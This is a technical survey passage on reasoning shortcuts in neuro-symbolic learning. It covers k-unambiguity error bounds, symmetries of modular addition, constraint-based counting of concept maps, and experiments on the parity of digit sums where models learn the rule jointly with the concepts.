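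The concept error is the probability that the classifier's most probable value is wrong for a random image. The label error is the probability that the rule, applied to the k predicted values, gives the wrong label.

Their condition on the rule is k-unambiguity. (They write M for the number of images, while the tutorial writes k.) A rule is k-unambiguous if

β*(c, …, c) ≠ β*(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′.

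Addition satisfies this, since k copies of c add up to kc. Multiplication does too, because the product is cᵏ. Exclusive-or does not, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have the label 0.

The condition concerns only repeated values because Wang and colleagues want a guarantee for every distribution of images. In the worst case, all the images are identical. If the classifier misclassifies them and the rule still gives the right label, no amount of data will correct the mistake. With an ambiguous rule, a classifier can therefore have a label error of 0 and a concept error of 1.

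A rule can fail this test and still identify the concepts under a more favourable distribution. Suppose the label indicates whether the first digit is smaller than the second. All doubles get the label "no", so the rule is as ambiguous as possible on repeated values. But if all hundred pairs occur and the extractor is shared, α must be strictly increasing to match the labels, and the only strictly increasing map from the ten digits to themselves is the identity.

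### Why the bound has a k-th root

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a k-unambiguous rule, the concept error is at most on the order of the k-th root of the label error as the label error goes to zero.

A calculation for two digits shows where the root comes from. Let e be the concept error. There are 10 × 9 = 90 possible confusions, such as reading a 4 as a 7, and their probabilities add up to e. If both images in a pair show a 4 and the classifier reads both as 7, it predicts 14 instead of 8. The same happens with any other confusion that occurs twice: the predicted sum is wrong. Since the images are independent, a confusion with probability p occurs twice with probability p². The sum of 90 such squares is smallest when all the confusions are equally likely, so

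label error ≥ e²/90, and therefore e ≤ √(90 × label error).

This bound is weak because it allows a concept error of up to 95% when the label error is 1%, and up to about 9.5% when the label error is 0.01%.

For some rules, the error rate on digits can be as high as the square root of the error rate on labels. Suppose the label is the product of two digits, and 99% of the images show a 0 while the rest show a 1. A classifier that reads every 1 as a 2 gets 1% of the digits wrong. If either image shows a 0, the product is still correct, so the label is wrong only when both images show a 1, which happens in 0.01% of the pairs.

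Changing one digit always changes the sum, so an error in only one digit can't go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues call a rule 1-unambiguous if there is at least one position where changing the value always changes the label. They prove that if a rule is both 1-unambiguous and k-unambiguous, the concept error is at most proportional to the label error.

For the sum of two digits, the model predicts the wrong label whenever it misreads exactly one of the images, so

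label error ≥ 2e(1 − e).

A small label error therefore means that e is close to either 0 or 1. If the label error is below 1/360, the earlier bound puts e below one half, which rules out values near 1. The concept error is then no larger than the label error. For instance, if the label error is 0.2%, the concept error is at most about 0.1%, whereas the square-root bound alone would allow 42%.

Both conditions are necessary for this argument. Exclusive-or is 1-unambiguous, since flipping one bit always changes the label, but it isn't 2-unambiguous. A classifier that swaps 0 and 1 makes no label errors and gets every bit wrong.

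### How many examples are enough

The sample-size theorem of Wang and colleagues concerns a classifier that predicts every training label correctly. Let V be the number of values a concept can take, ε the concept error one is willing to accept and δ the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. Let d be the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of multi-class classifiers is. For a k-unambiguous rule, the concept error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of training examples m satisfies

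m ≥ C₀ · V²ᵏ⁻²/εᵏ · [ d · log(6Vkd) · log(V²ᵏ⁻²/εᵏ) + log(1/δ) ],

where C₀ is a constant that does not depend on the problem. If the rule is also 1-unambiguous and ε is small enough, a much smaller number suffices:

m ≥ C₁ · 1/ε · [ d · log(6Vkd) · log(2/ε) + log(1/δ) ].

For two digits and a target error of 1%, the leading factor is V²/ε² = 1,000,000 in the first formula and 1/ε = 100 in the second. To get numbers of images, we would still have to multiply in the constants and the terms in brackets, but the leading factors show how much easier a sum is than the worst k-unambiguous rule.

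The theorem also requires d to be finite and the class to contain a classifier with zero label error. For a k-unambiguous rule, zero label error implies zero concept error, so the second requirement means that each image determines its digit. Wang and colleagues therefore still assume invertibility, although they do not list it separately.

Independent draws serve the same purpose as complete support, because every double will eventually occur if each digit has a nonzero probability. A training set limited to a few chosen sums violates this condition, even if it is very large. The guarantee also depends on reading the images separately, and Marconato and colleagues describe extending it to more general extractors as an open problem.

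Finding the classifier with the fewest wrong labels is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. Practitioners instead minimise a smooth loss, usually the negative log-likelihood under the summing layer. Computing this loss can also take a lot of computation, because k digits have 10ᵏ combinations. Some systems therefore keep only the most probable combinations. If the sum is 2 and the classifier considers a 1 unlikely for either image, the loss might include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but omit (1, 1). Wang and colleagues derive a separate error bound for this shortened loss. Keeping more combinations lowers the training error but increases the number of examples needed.

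## Addition with wrap-around: symmetry and tests for a unique solution

Under ordinary addition, two different extractors could not shift the digits, because no digit lies below 0 or above 9. Modular addition removes these limits. The concepts take the values 0 to n − 1, and the label is

y = (c₁ + c₂) mod n,

the remainder of the sum after division by n. Hours on a clock add up this way with n = 12: five hours after nine o'clock, it is two. Suppose that all n² pairs occur in training and that invertibility and determinism hold.

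### Which shifts fit the labels

A shared extractor with concept map α fits the labels if

α(a) + α(b) ≡ a + b (mod n) for all a and b,

where ≡ means that both sides leave the same remainder. Write s(a) = α(a) − a for the amount by which the extractor shifts the value a. The condition becomes s(a) + s(b) ≡ 0. Holding b fixed while a varies shows that every value has the same shift t, and setting b = a gives 2t ≡ 0 (mod n).

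If n is odd, only t = 0 satisfies 2t ≡ 0 (mod n), so the identity is the only solution. If n is even, t = n/2 works too. With n = 10, the extractor can map 0 to 5, 1 to 6 and 7 to 2, because two errors of 5 add to 10 and leave the remainder unchanged. Exclusive-or is the case n = 2, where the shift by 1 swaps the two bits.

With two different extractors, one can add any t as long as the other subtracts it, so there are n solutions. The difference, y = (c₁ − c₂) mod n, also has n solutions, even with a shared extractor, because adding the same t to both concepts leaves y unchanged.

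| Label (mod n) | Extractor | Fitting concept maps | n = 9 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ + c₂ | shared | 1 if n is odd, 2 if even | 1 | 2 |
| c₁ + c₂ | two different ones | n | 9 | 10 |
| c₁ − c₂ | shared | n | 9 | 10 |
| c₁ + c₂ | one network reading both images | n^(n²) | ≈ 2 × 10⁷⁷ | 10¹⁰⁰ |

Uniqueness also depends on the number of images. With k images and a shared extractor, the shift t must satisfy kt ≡ 0 (mod n), which has gcd(k, n) solutions. For parity, n = 2, so a shared extractor identifies the bits from the parity of three images but not from the parity of two.

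If the extractor reads the images separately, allowing it to be uncertain adds no further solutions under the summing layer. When the sum is certain, each possible value of the second reading leaves only one possible value for the first.

### Identifiability as the absence of symmetry

Call a reordering σ of the concept values a symmetry of the rule if it leaves every label unchanged:

β*(σ(a), σ(b)) = β*(a, b) for all a and b.

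When all pairs occur in training and the extractor is shared, the identity is the only deterministic solution exactly when it is the rule's only symmetry. Every symmetry is a concept map that fits the labels, so a second symmetry gives a second solution. Conversely, any map that fits the labels and keeps all values distinct is a symmetry. A map that merges two values, v and w, can fit the labels only if v and w lead to the same label in every combination. In that case, swapping v and w is a symmetry. For two different extractors, the same argument works if σ may reorder the values differently in each position.

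In the tutorial, Marconato and colleagues also trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rule. For example, pedestrians and red lights are interchangeable in "stop if either is present".

The equivalence no longer holds when some pairs are missing from the training set. Addition of digits has no symmetry, yet 59 wrong assignments fitted the two sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2. These assignments satisfy the training examples but do not preserve the sums of all other pairs. For such data sets, one has to examine the training examples themselves.

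### One solution or several

In *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He and Li (2025) turn the training set into a constraint satisfaction problem, in which variables must take values that satisfy given conditions. Each true concept value is a variable, its unknown value is the one the model assigns to it, and each training example is a condition. They prove that a task is learnable if and only if this problem has exactly one solution.

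The theorem covers only extractors that assign the same value to all images of a digit and different values to images of different digits. He and Li argue that pre-training can produce such clusters of images. A model with this property can learn 0 from the example 0 + 0 = 0, then 1 from 0 + 1 = 1, and so on. Without some such restriction, the negative result for unrestricted extractors applies.

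For a task with one solution, they also give a sufficient number of examples,

N > (1/κ) · log(|B| / ε),

where B is the set of possible concept vectors and κ is the smallest probability of any of them. With 100 equally likely pairs of digits and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 921 examples. The proof bounds the chance that some pair never appears. If every pair has appeared, a model of the restricted kind that fits all the examples makes no concept errors.

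When there are several solutions, He and Li bound the average concept error by d/L, where d is the number of the L values on which the solutions differ. Their main example keeps the digits 0 to 9 but takes the sum modulo a base that can be smaller than 10. In base 9, the digits 0 and 9 have the same effect on every label, so a model can swap them. Here d = 2 and L = 10, so the bound is 0.2. The bound assumes that all digits are equally common. If 40% of the images showed a 0 or a 9, the swap would give the wrong digit for 40% of them.

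The shift argument gives the number of solutions for each base. The disagreements below match those He and Li report for bases 2, 3, 4 and 9 and for both combinations.

| Base of the sum | One-to-one maps that fit | Digits in dispute among them | All maps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28,800 | 10 | 19,531,250 |
| 3 | 864 | 10 | 186,624 |
| 4 | 144 | 10 | 16,848 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
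| 2 and 3 together | 16 | 8 | 320 |
| 3 and 4 together | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bases 9 and 10 both have two one-to-one solutions, but in base 10 the wrong one shifts every digit by 5, so the number of solutions is a poor guide to the size of the error. The bound d/L is not an estimate of the error either. In base 10 the bound is 1, while a model that learned each solution half the time would have an average error of 0.5.

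Training on bases 3 and 4 together leaves a single solution. Base 3 requires α(a) ≡ a (mod 3), and base 4 allows a shift of 0 or 2. Together they allow only a shift of 0 or 6 modulo 12, and a shift of 6 is ruled out because it would turn a 4 into a 10, which is not a single digit. In He and Li's experiments on handwritten digits, networks learned the concepts from bases 3 and 4 but not from bases 2 and 3.

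Considering only one-to-one maps overstates how well bases 2 and 3 determine the digits. Under that restriction, the digits 4 and 5 always keep their values. But a network that merges digits can shift everything by 3 modulo 6 and still get every label right. It then maps 1 and 7 to 4, 2 and 8 to 5, 4 to 1, and 5 to 2, so none of the ten digits is guaranteed to keep its value.

### Constraint graphs and the discrimination property

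Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, also treat concept maps as solutions of a constraint problem and ask what makes the solution unique. They start with four kinds of image, n₀ to n₃, whose intended values are 0 to 3. The constraints are

α(n₀) + α(n₃) = 3 and α(n₁) + α(n₂) = 3.

Eight one-to-one maps satisfy both, and seven of them are shortcuts. One pair of images must get the values 0 and 3, and the other pair 1 and 2. There are two ways to assign these value pairs to the image pairs and two orders within each pair, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 maps.

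Takemura and colleagues show where this freedom comes from by drawing a graph with a node for each kind of image and an edge between any two that appear in the same constraint. In the example, the graph splits into two disconnected parts, and the order of the values in one part has no effect on the other. If a label shows that n₁ means 1, then n₂ must be 2, but the values of n₀ and n₃ can still be swapped. A second label, for n₀ or n₃, determines the rest. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer than two labels, because one label has only four possible values and cannot distinguish eight maps.

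A disconnected graph can still have a unique solution. The MNIST-Half task has the training sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, with the digits 0 to 4 as possible values. Its graph has two parts, but the intended map is the only one-to-one map that fits the sums. If digits may share a value, two more maps fit, and one of them sends 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 2 and 3.

Swapping pairs of values would be a convenient test for uniqueness. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints discriminative if swapping two concept values in a fitting map never produces another fitting map. This property is necessary for a unique one-to-one solution, because swapping two values in that solution gives a different map, which cannot fit.

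The property is not sufficient. Their counterexample has three kinds of image and two constraints:

α(n₁) ≡ α(n₀) + 1 and α(n₂) ≡ α(n₁) + 1 (mod 3).

These constraints concern differences, so shifting every value in a solution by the same amount gives another solution. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping two values in any of these reverses the cyclic order and violates a constraint, so the set is discriminative, even though two shortcuts remain and the graph is connected. A shift by 1 moves all three values, which no single swap can do. The sum modulo 10 with a shared extractor also passes the test, because its one shortcut consists of five simultaneous swaps, and making only one of them changes some labels.

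Checking for symmetries of the whole solution set, meaning reorderings that turn every solution into a solution, is not enough to show that a solution is unique. For example, adding the condition that α(n₀) is not 2 leaves (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0). The shift by 1 turns the first into the second, but it turns the second into (2, 0, 1), which the condition excludes, so the shift is not a symmetry of the set. The set has only the trivial symmetry but still contains two solutions. Takemura and colleagues leave a general sufficient condition as an open problem.

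### Counting solutions with countrss

Without such a condition, a solver can examine the maps directly. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks prone to shortcuts, and countrss, a program that counts the concept maps fitting a task. The program assumes invertibility and determinism and needs no trained model.

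The program represents a concept map as a matrix of zeros and ones. For ten digits and a shared extractor, a 10 × 10 matrix is enough, where an entry is 1 if the extractor classifies the column's digit as the row's digit. A logical formula requires every combination in the training set to get the right label. Each satisfying assignment of this formula is one fitting map, so counting maps becomes #SAT, the problem of counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula.

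For an unrestricted extractor, the count has a closed formula, so this machinery isn't needed. Bortolotti and colleagues extend the formula to incomplete training sets, where each missing combination can map to any concept vector. The formula fails when the architecture processes concepts separately, because the output for one combination then constrains the output for others. Bortolotti and colleagues built countrss for this case.

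They ran it on three bits. With all eight combinations in training, there were 6 maps for "and" and 24 for the exclusive-or. With a single training example, there were 192 for the exclusive-or, and either 48 or 336 for "and", depending on whether the label was 1 or 0. All five numbers follow if each predicted bit depends on a different true bit, which it may copy, flip, or ignore, with a constant output of 0 or 1. This gives 3! × 4³ = 384 candidates. With complete data, "and" allows only reordering the bits, in 3! = 6 ways. The exclusive-or also allows an even number of flips, which multiplies the count by 4.

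Bortolotti and colleagues call all of these maps shortcuts, but the totals include the intended map. The totals also assume that the bits can swap places. If the design fixes which image each output reads, "and" has a unique solution and exclusive-or has four.

Exact counting can take too long on larger tasks, so countrss can also use approximate counting. The usual method adds random parity conditions to the formula, each of which removes about half of the solutions. Once few enough remain to list, the counter scales their number back up to estimate the total. These counters guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count, where the user chooses ε and δ. With ε = 0.8 and a true count of 1,000, that range is about 556 to 1,800, which is precise enough to compare two ambiguous tasks. To establish uniqueness, it is simpler to exclude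 the intended map and check whether the solver finds another.

### Searching for a second solution

Takemura and colleagues do this with answer-set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver lists every assignment that satisfies a set of rules. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Let the solver assign one concept value to each kind of image and, if desired, require the values to be distinct.
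2. Add every training constraint as a prohibition, for example against any map in which α(n₀) + α(n₃) differs from 3.
3. Check that the intended map satisfies all the constraints.
4. Exclude the intended map and search for others.

If an exhaustive search finds nothing, no other one-to-one map fits. The search does not cover maps that merge values, so the procedure would classify MNIST-Half as free of shortcuts despite the two merging maps. A user who cannot rule out merging should drop the one-to-one requirement in the first step.

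Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a solution is unique is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. However, their searches on eight rsbench tasks took less than 0.6 seconds each, with a limit of 10,000 maps. They also tested a repair procedure that picks a shortcut, finds a kind of image to which it assigns the wrong value, and sets the correct value for that kind, repeating until no shortcut remains.

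| Task | Variables | Shortcuts, merging allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Values fixed by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Equations with digits | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 8 | ≥ 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Rendered 3D objects | 8 | ≥ 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Real driving scenes | 21 | ≥ 10,000 | ≥ 10,000 | 21 |
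| Synthetic driving scenes | 21 | ≥ 10,000 | ≥ 10,000 | failed |

The counts in the last four rows come from two to eight hand-made examples per task, and the task with coloured shapes has 8 concepts instead of the full 18. More training data could only remove solutions, so the counts may overstate the ambiguity of the full data sets.

For the digit tasks, one or two fixed values are enough. For the coloured shapes and the real driving scenes, the repair fixed every variable (8 and 21, respectively), which amounts to complete concept supervision. The two failures are puzzling because each round of the repair fixes a variable that was still free, so 8 and 21 rounds should always be enough, well below the limit of 100. Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure on synthetic driving scenes to weak constraints, but the cause is more likely the implementation or the encoding than the tasks.

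## The parity of a sum: learning the rule along with the concepts

In every task so far, an engineer supplied the rule that turns concepts into a label. Bortolotti and colleagues study models that have to learn this rule as well, using a task they call MNIST-SumParity. The input is a pair of handwritten digits, and the label is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The model has to learn both which digits the images show and how to compute the label from them, using only this one bit per pair.

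Unless stated otherwise, assume that all hundred pairs occur in training, that invertibility and determinism hold, and that one shared extractor reads both images.

### Correct up to relabelling

If the model learns its own rule, the extractor's outputs have no predetermined meanings. One of the models that Bortolotti and colleagues trained on ordinary addition used output 0 for images of a 4 and output 7 for images of a 0. Its inference layer learned a matching table, in which the entry for outputs 0 and 0 was 8 (4 + 4) and the entry for outputs 0 and 7 was 4 (4 + 0). Renaming the ten outputs turns this table into the usual addition table, so it would be unreasonable to call the model wrong.

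Bortolotti and colleagues therefore define correctness for the extractor and the inference layer together. A model has the intended semantics if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

where P reorders the concepts and ψ relabels the values of each concept separately without merging any. The second equation requires the inference layer to undo both changes before it applies the true rule. A model with this property predicts the right label for every combination of true concepts, including combinations that were missing from training.

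The relabelling has to treat each concept separately, so the definition excludes an extractor that outputs g₁ and (g₁ + g₂) mod 10. A suitable inference layer could recover both digits from these outputs, but the second output combines the two digits, so a person inspecting the model could not read it as either one.

A user still needs some labelled images to find out which output stands for which digit. Bortolotti and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching between outputs and true values with the highest total correlation.

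The new standard is more lenient than the one for a fixed rule. An extractor that swaps 0 and 1 is a reasoning shortcut when the rule is fixed as exclusive-or, but a harmless relabelling when the model learns the rule.

### Joint reasoning shortcuts

A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that reaches the maximum likelihood without the intended semantics. In the parity task, the extractor can output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The inference layer then needs only four entries, one for each pair of outputs, to predict every label correctly. But the extractor would not work for adding numbers, because it only distinguishes even digits from odd ones.

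Here the concepts are wrong even if the rule is right. Conversely, if some digit pairs are missing from training, the extractor can classify every digit correctly while the inference layer gives wrong labels for those pairs. Both parts can also be wrong at once, as in the biased version of the task below.

An extractor α can fit the parity labels exactly when it never merges an even digit with an odd one, meaning it never gives them the same output. If α merges digits a and a′, the model predicts the same label for (a, b) and (a′, b) whatever β is, so a and a′ must have the same parity for the model to fit the labels. Conversely, if α merges no even digit with an odd one, some β fits all the labels. If α merges no digits, the labels determine all hundred entries of β and the model has the intended semantics. The joint shortcuts in this task are therefore exactly the models that merge digits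 of the same parity.

The argument works for any rule on two concepts, as long as all pairs occur and the extractor is shared. Joint shortcuts exist if and only if two concept values have the same effect on the label in every combination. No two digits have the same effect under ordinary addition. This confirms Bortolotti and colleagues' claim that MNIST-Add has no joint shortcuts when the model processes the digits separately. Addition modulo 10 has none either, although shifting every digit by 5 is a shortcut when the rule is given. Learning the rule makes these tasks easier, but only because fewer solutions count as errors.

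What counts as a shortcut also depends on which concepts the designer chooses. If the true concepts are the parities of the two digits and the extractor has two outputs, the task becomes the exclusive-or of two bits, which has no joint shortcuts. The extractor that keeps only parity is then the intended one. Bortolotti and colleagues allow any set of true concepts that satisfies the assumptions, and they note that a coarser set may reduce the number of shortcuts.

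### Counting the pairs that fit

For deterministic models, the number of joint shortcuts is

Σ₍α,β₎ 1{β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support} − C.

The sum counts the pairs of a concept map and an inference layer that fit every training label. C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. It equals the number of ways to relabel each concept's values, multiplied across concepts, times the number of ways to reorder concepts that have equally many values. For two digits, C = 2! × 10! × 10! ≈ 2.6 × 10¹³. A shared extractor with a fixed order of images can realise only 10! of these pairs.

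If the rule is fixed, the formula reduces to the number of fitting concept maps minus one, the count that Marconato and colleagues derived in 2023. Subtracting only one returns to the stricter standard. For example, swapping 0 and 2 counts as a shortcut under the fixed parity rule, although it satisfies the definition of intended semantics.

To show how much learning the rule adds, Bortolotti and colleagues compare 64 shortcuts with about 100,000 joint shortcuts for digits in the range [0, 4]. These numbers do not fit the digits 0 to 4. A direct count with a shared extractor gives the following:

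| Digits | Shortcuts, rule given | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused entries of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 5 | 192 | 6 |
| 0 to 3 | 31 | 55,296 | 60 |
| 0 to 4 | 179 | 57,917,440 | 740 |

For the digits 0 to 4 with the rule given, an extractor can preserve the parities of all the digits in 3³ × 2² = 108 ways or flip them all in 2³ × 3² = 72 ways. Only one of these 180 maps is the intended one.

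The preprint's appendix lists 63 shortcuts and roughly 111,000 joint ones in the row labelled N = 4. Both numbers match the digits 0 to 3 if the count also includes models whose two outputs are swapped, so that the first output reads the second image. Including these models doubles the number of fitting models, and 2 × 32 − 1 = 63. The next row, with about 370 shortcuts and 116 million joint ones, likewise matches the digits 0 to 4. The comparison in the main text therefore seems to be off by one digit, and the final version repeats it.

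The last column of the table is a better measure of the gap. With the digits 0 to 4, the extractor that keeps only parity uses two of its five outputs, so training fixes four of the 25 entries of β. The other 21 can take any value, which gives 2²¹, or about two million, different inference layers for a single concept map. These entries affect predictions only if someone edits the concepts by hand or attaches a different extractor. If we ignore them, learning the rule raises the count from 179 to 740.

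For all ten digits, 833,763,690 concept maps fit the labels when paired with some inference layer, and 3,628,800 of these only relabel the digits. When the rule is given, 19,531,250 maps fit. Learning the rule therefore multiplies the number of maps that fit by about 43, much less than one would expect from the raw joint counts.

### The identifiability theorem with a learned rule

The theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues assumes invertibility, determinism and extremality (spreading belief over conflicting concept vectors does not increase label probability), as does the theorem for a given rule. Under these assumptions, if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the intended semantics.

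A learned inference layer can also be uncertain, so the proof needs an extra first step. This step shows that a model with the summing layer is optimal only if β assigns a single label with certainty to every concept vector the extractor uses. The proof then holds this β fixed and mixes concept maps, as it does when the rule is given.

The printed proof assumes here that only one deterministic concept map fits a given β. This assumption can fail when the count is zero. For the exclusive-or with a shared extractor, the identity and the swap of 0 and 1 both fit the same β, and both have the intended semantics.

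For extractors that read each part separately, a different argument gives the same conclusion, at least with the summing layer. Suppose the count is zero, but an optimal extractor is uncertain whether to output v or w for some true value. Pick one possible output for every true value. Any such choice, together with β, is a deterministic model that fits all the labels, so each choice must be one-to-one. Take two choices that differ only at the uncertain value, where one outputs v and the other w. They can't both be one-to-one, because the other true values use every output but one. So the extractor cannot be uncertain.

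With an unrestricted learned rule, the count of joint shortcuts can be zero only if the training data contain every combination of concepts. When a combination is missing, a model can predict all concepts correctly and still have any label in that combination's entry of β, which already counts as a joint shortcut. By contrast, four training sums were enough to identify four digits when the rule of addition was given.

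Second, the extractor must not be able to permute the concept vectors arbitrarily. For two bits, the rule 2c₁ + c₂ leaves no shortcuts when the model is given the rule. If the model has to learthe rule and a single network reads the whole input, the extractor can permute the four concept vectors in any of 4! = 24 ways and β can undo the permutation. Only eight of these permutations just reorder or relabel the individual bits, so the other 16 are joint shortcuts.

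The same construction works whenever there are two or more concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues state the theorem for unrestricted extractors, but its premise can hold for such extractors only when there is a single concept. The theorem is informative about digits because the model processes the two images separately, as all the models in their digit experiments do.

### Experiments on addition, parity and rendered scenes

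Bortolotti and colleagues trained six kinds of model using only labels. DeepProbLog was the reference because it alone was given the true rule. The concept bottleneck model has a linear inference layer, with one weight for each label and each pair of digits. Deep Symbolic Learning learns a truth table with fuzzy logic, and a variant uses probabilistic logic instead. Another variant, based on BEARS, combines one learned table with several extractors. The self-explainable neural network weights its concepts differently for each input and includes a reconstruction penalty, so it does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

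Each of the two digit tasks used 42,000 training examples. A third task, adapted from the Clevr data set, has 6,000 rendered scenes, each with two to four objects that differ in shape, colour, material and size. Logical conditions assign each scene to one of three classes. For example, a scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder.

All scores are averages over five runs. To score the rule, Bortolotti and colleagues first match outputs to true values, then feed the matched true concepts into the learned inference layer and compare its labels with the correct ones. Concept collapse is the share of concept values that the model never predicts. Each cell gives the F1 scores for labels, concepts and rule, followed by collapse.

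| Model | Addition | Parity | Clevr |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.98 / 0.99 / – / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.43 / – / 0.36 | 0.99 / 0.25 / – / 0.57 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 / 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.99 / 0.19 / 0.01 / 0.35 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 / 0.98 / 1.00 / 0.01 | 0.94 / 0.07 / 0.52 / 0.80 | – |
| Variant with probabilistic logic | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.07 / 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.22 / 0.01 / 0.57 |
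| Variant with several extractors | 0.76 / 0.87 / 0.67 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.30 / 0.36 / 0.22 | – |
| Self-explainable network | 0.97 / 0.80 / 0.75 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.49 / 0.53 / 0.01 | – |

On addition, which has no joint shortcuts, the concept bottleneck model and Deep Symbolic Learning recovered both the digits and the rule almost perfectly. On parity, no model scored above 0.49 on the concepts, although most predicted nearly all labels correctly.

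The parity scores of Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic variant are what one would expect if both models kept only the parity of each digit. Such a model uses two of its ten outputs, a collapse of 0.8. Each output covers five digits but can match only one, with precision 1/5 and recall 1. That gives an F1 of 1/3 for two digits and 0 for the other eight, or about 0.07 on average. The model also uses only four of the hundred entries in its table, so a rule score near one half is unsurprising.

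Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the collapse to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest function that fits. Counting alone would not predict this, because only 90 of the 834 million concept maps that fit the parity labels use just two outputs. Yet training repeatedly arrived at such maps or close to them.

DeepProbLog also merged digits on parity, so supplying the rule was not enough. On Clevr, the labels cannot determine the colours, because the class conditions mention only blue and yellow. The other six colours have the same effect on every label, so a model can merge them without losing accuracy.

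### A training set with one kind of pair missing

The biased version of the parity task leaves out all pairs in which the first digit is even and the second is odd. A model can then fit the training labels by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's. The difference is 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. For the missing pairs it is −1, which isn't a valid label.

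Bortolotti and colleagues trained the concept bottleneck model on this data with and without two kinds of extra supervision. One is concept labels, which identify the digits in the images. The other is rule supervision, which trains the inference layer to output the correct label when given the true concepts as input.

| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Label F1, seen pairs | Label F1, unseen pairs | Rule F1, unseen pairs |
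|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| full | full | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Every unseen pair has an odd sum, so a score of 0.01, which is worse than random guessing, means the model almost always answered "even".

Full concept labels raised the score only to 0.40. With these labels the extractor learns to recognize the digits, but no training example affects the entries of β for the missing pairs. Marconato and colleagues also note in the tutorial that concept supervision can lead to accurate concepts without recovering the rule. Even without an artificial split like this one, if two concepts nearly always occur together in the training data, the inference layer can rely on either one, regardless of which one the true rule uses.

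The second row is harder to explain. A sum has the same parity in either order, so if the inference layer had learned the parity rule for all pairs, a shared extractor that fits (odd, even) pairs would also handle (even, odd) pairs. The label score of 0.01 suggests that training never satisfied the rule supervision, or that this supervision omitted the missing pairs. The success in the last row is evidence against the second explanation.

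In the last row, the model predicts unseen labels almost perfectly, but its rule score is only 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that even this model lacks the intended semantics. The metric may partly explain the low score. All 25 unseen pairs have the same label, so if F1 is averaged over both labels, a single wrong entry lowers it from 1 to about 0.49.

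### Which remedies helped

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the usual remedies on the unbiased parity task, with increasing amounts of supervision. They kept only the models with the best label scores, so a poor fit would not explain the failures. Concept labels improved every measure. Reconstruction, entropy maximisation and contrastive learning improved neither the concept score nor the rule score, even in combination. Rule supervision didn't help either, which makes sense because the parity task has millions of shortcuts even when the rule is correct.

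Contrastive learning reduced collapse, but low collapse is weak evidence of good concepts. The measure counts an output as used if the model predicts it at least once. An extractor could sort the odd digits into five outputs by the slant of the handwriting and have zero collapse, even though it couldn't tell a 3 from a 7. The self-explainable network had a collapse of 0.01 on parity but scored only 0.49 on the concepts.

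The failure of reconstruction is more surprising, because all joint shortcuts in the parity task merge digits, and in theory reconstruction should remove every one of them. It would not need to distinguish the correct one-to-one map from the others, since they all count as relabellings. In these experiments, however, the reconstruction penalty had a weight of only 0.01, and a decoder that can find the digit in the style variables does not need the concepts.

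On Clevr, Bortolotti and colleagues tried only contrastive learning, with similar results. Two to four objects with 96 possible descriptions each allow about 86 million combinations. They supervised the rule on at most 500 of these, and the learned rule did not generalise to the rest.

### Near-optimal models and larger tasks

The theorem covers only models that satisfy extremality and reach the maximum likelihood exactly. A concept bottleneck model with a softmax output can only approach this maximum as its weights grow, because softmax turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly 0 or 1. It also doesn't satisfy extremality for arbitrary weights.

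Bortolotti and colleagues prove that extremality holds in the special case where, for every concept vector, the top label's weight exceeds every other weight by at least log M and the other weights lie within log M of each other. Here M is larger than L − 1, where L is the number of labels. The top label then has a probability of at least 1/(1 + (L − 1)/M). For the 19 possible sums of two digits, a margin log M of about 7.5 guarantees the top label a probability of at least 99%. In a well-trained addition model, they found that extremality held for 95% of the pairs of concept vectors with different labels, and the remaining pairs violated it by at most 0.0014.

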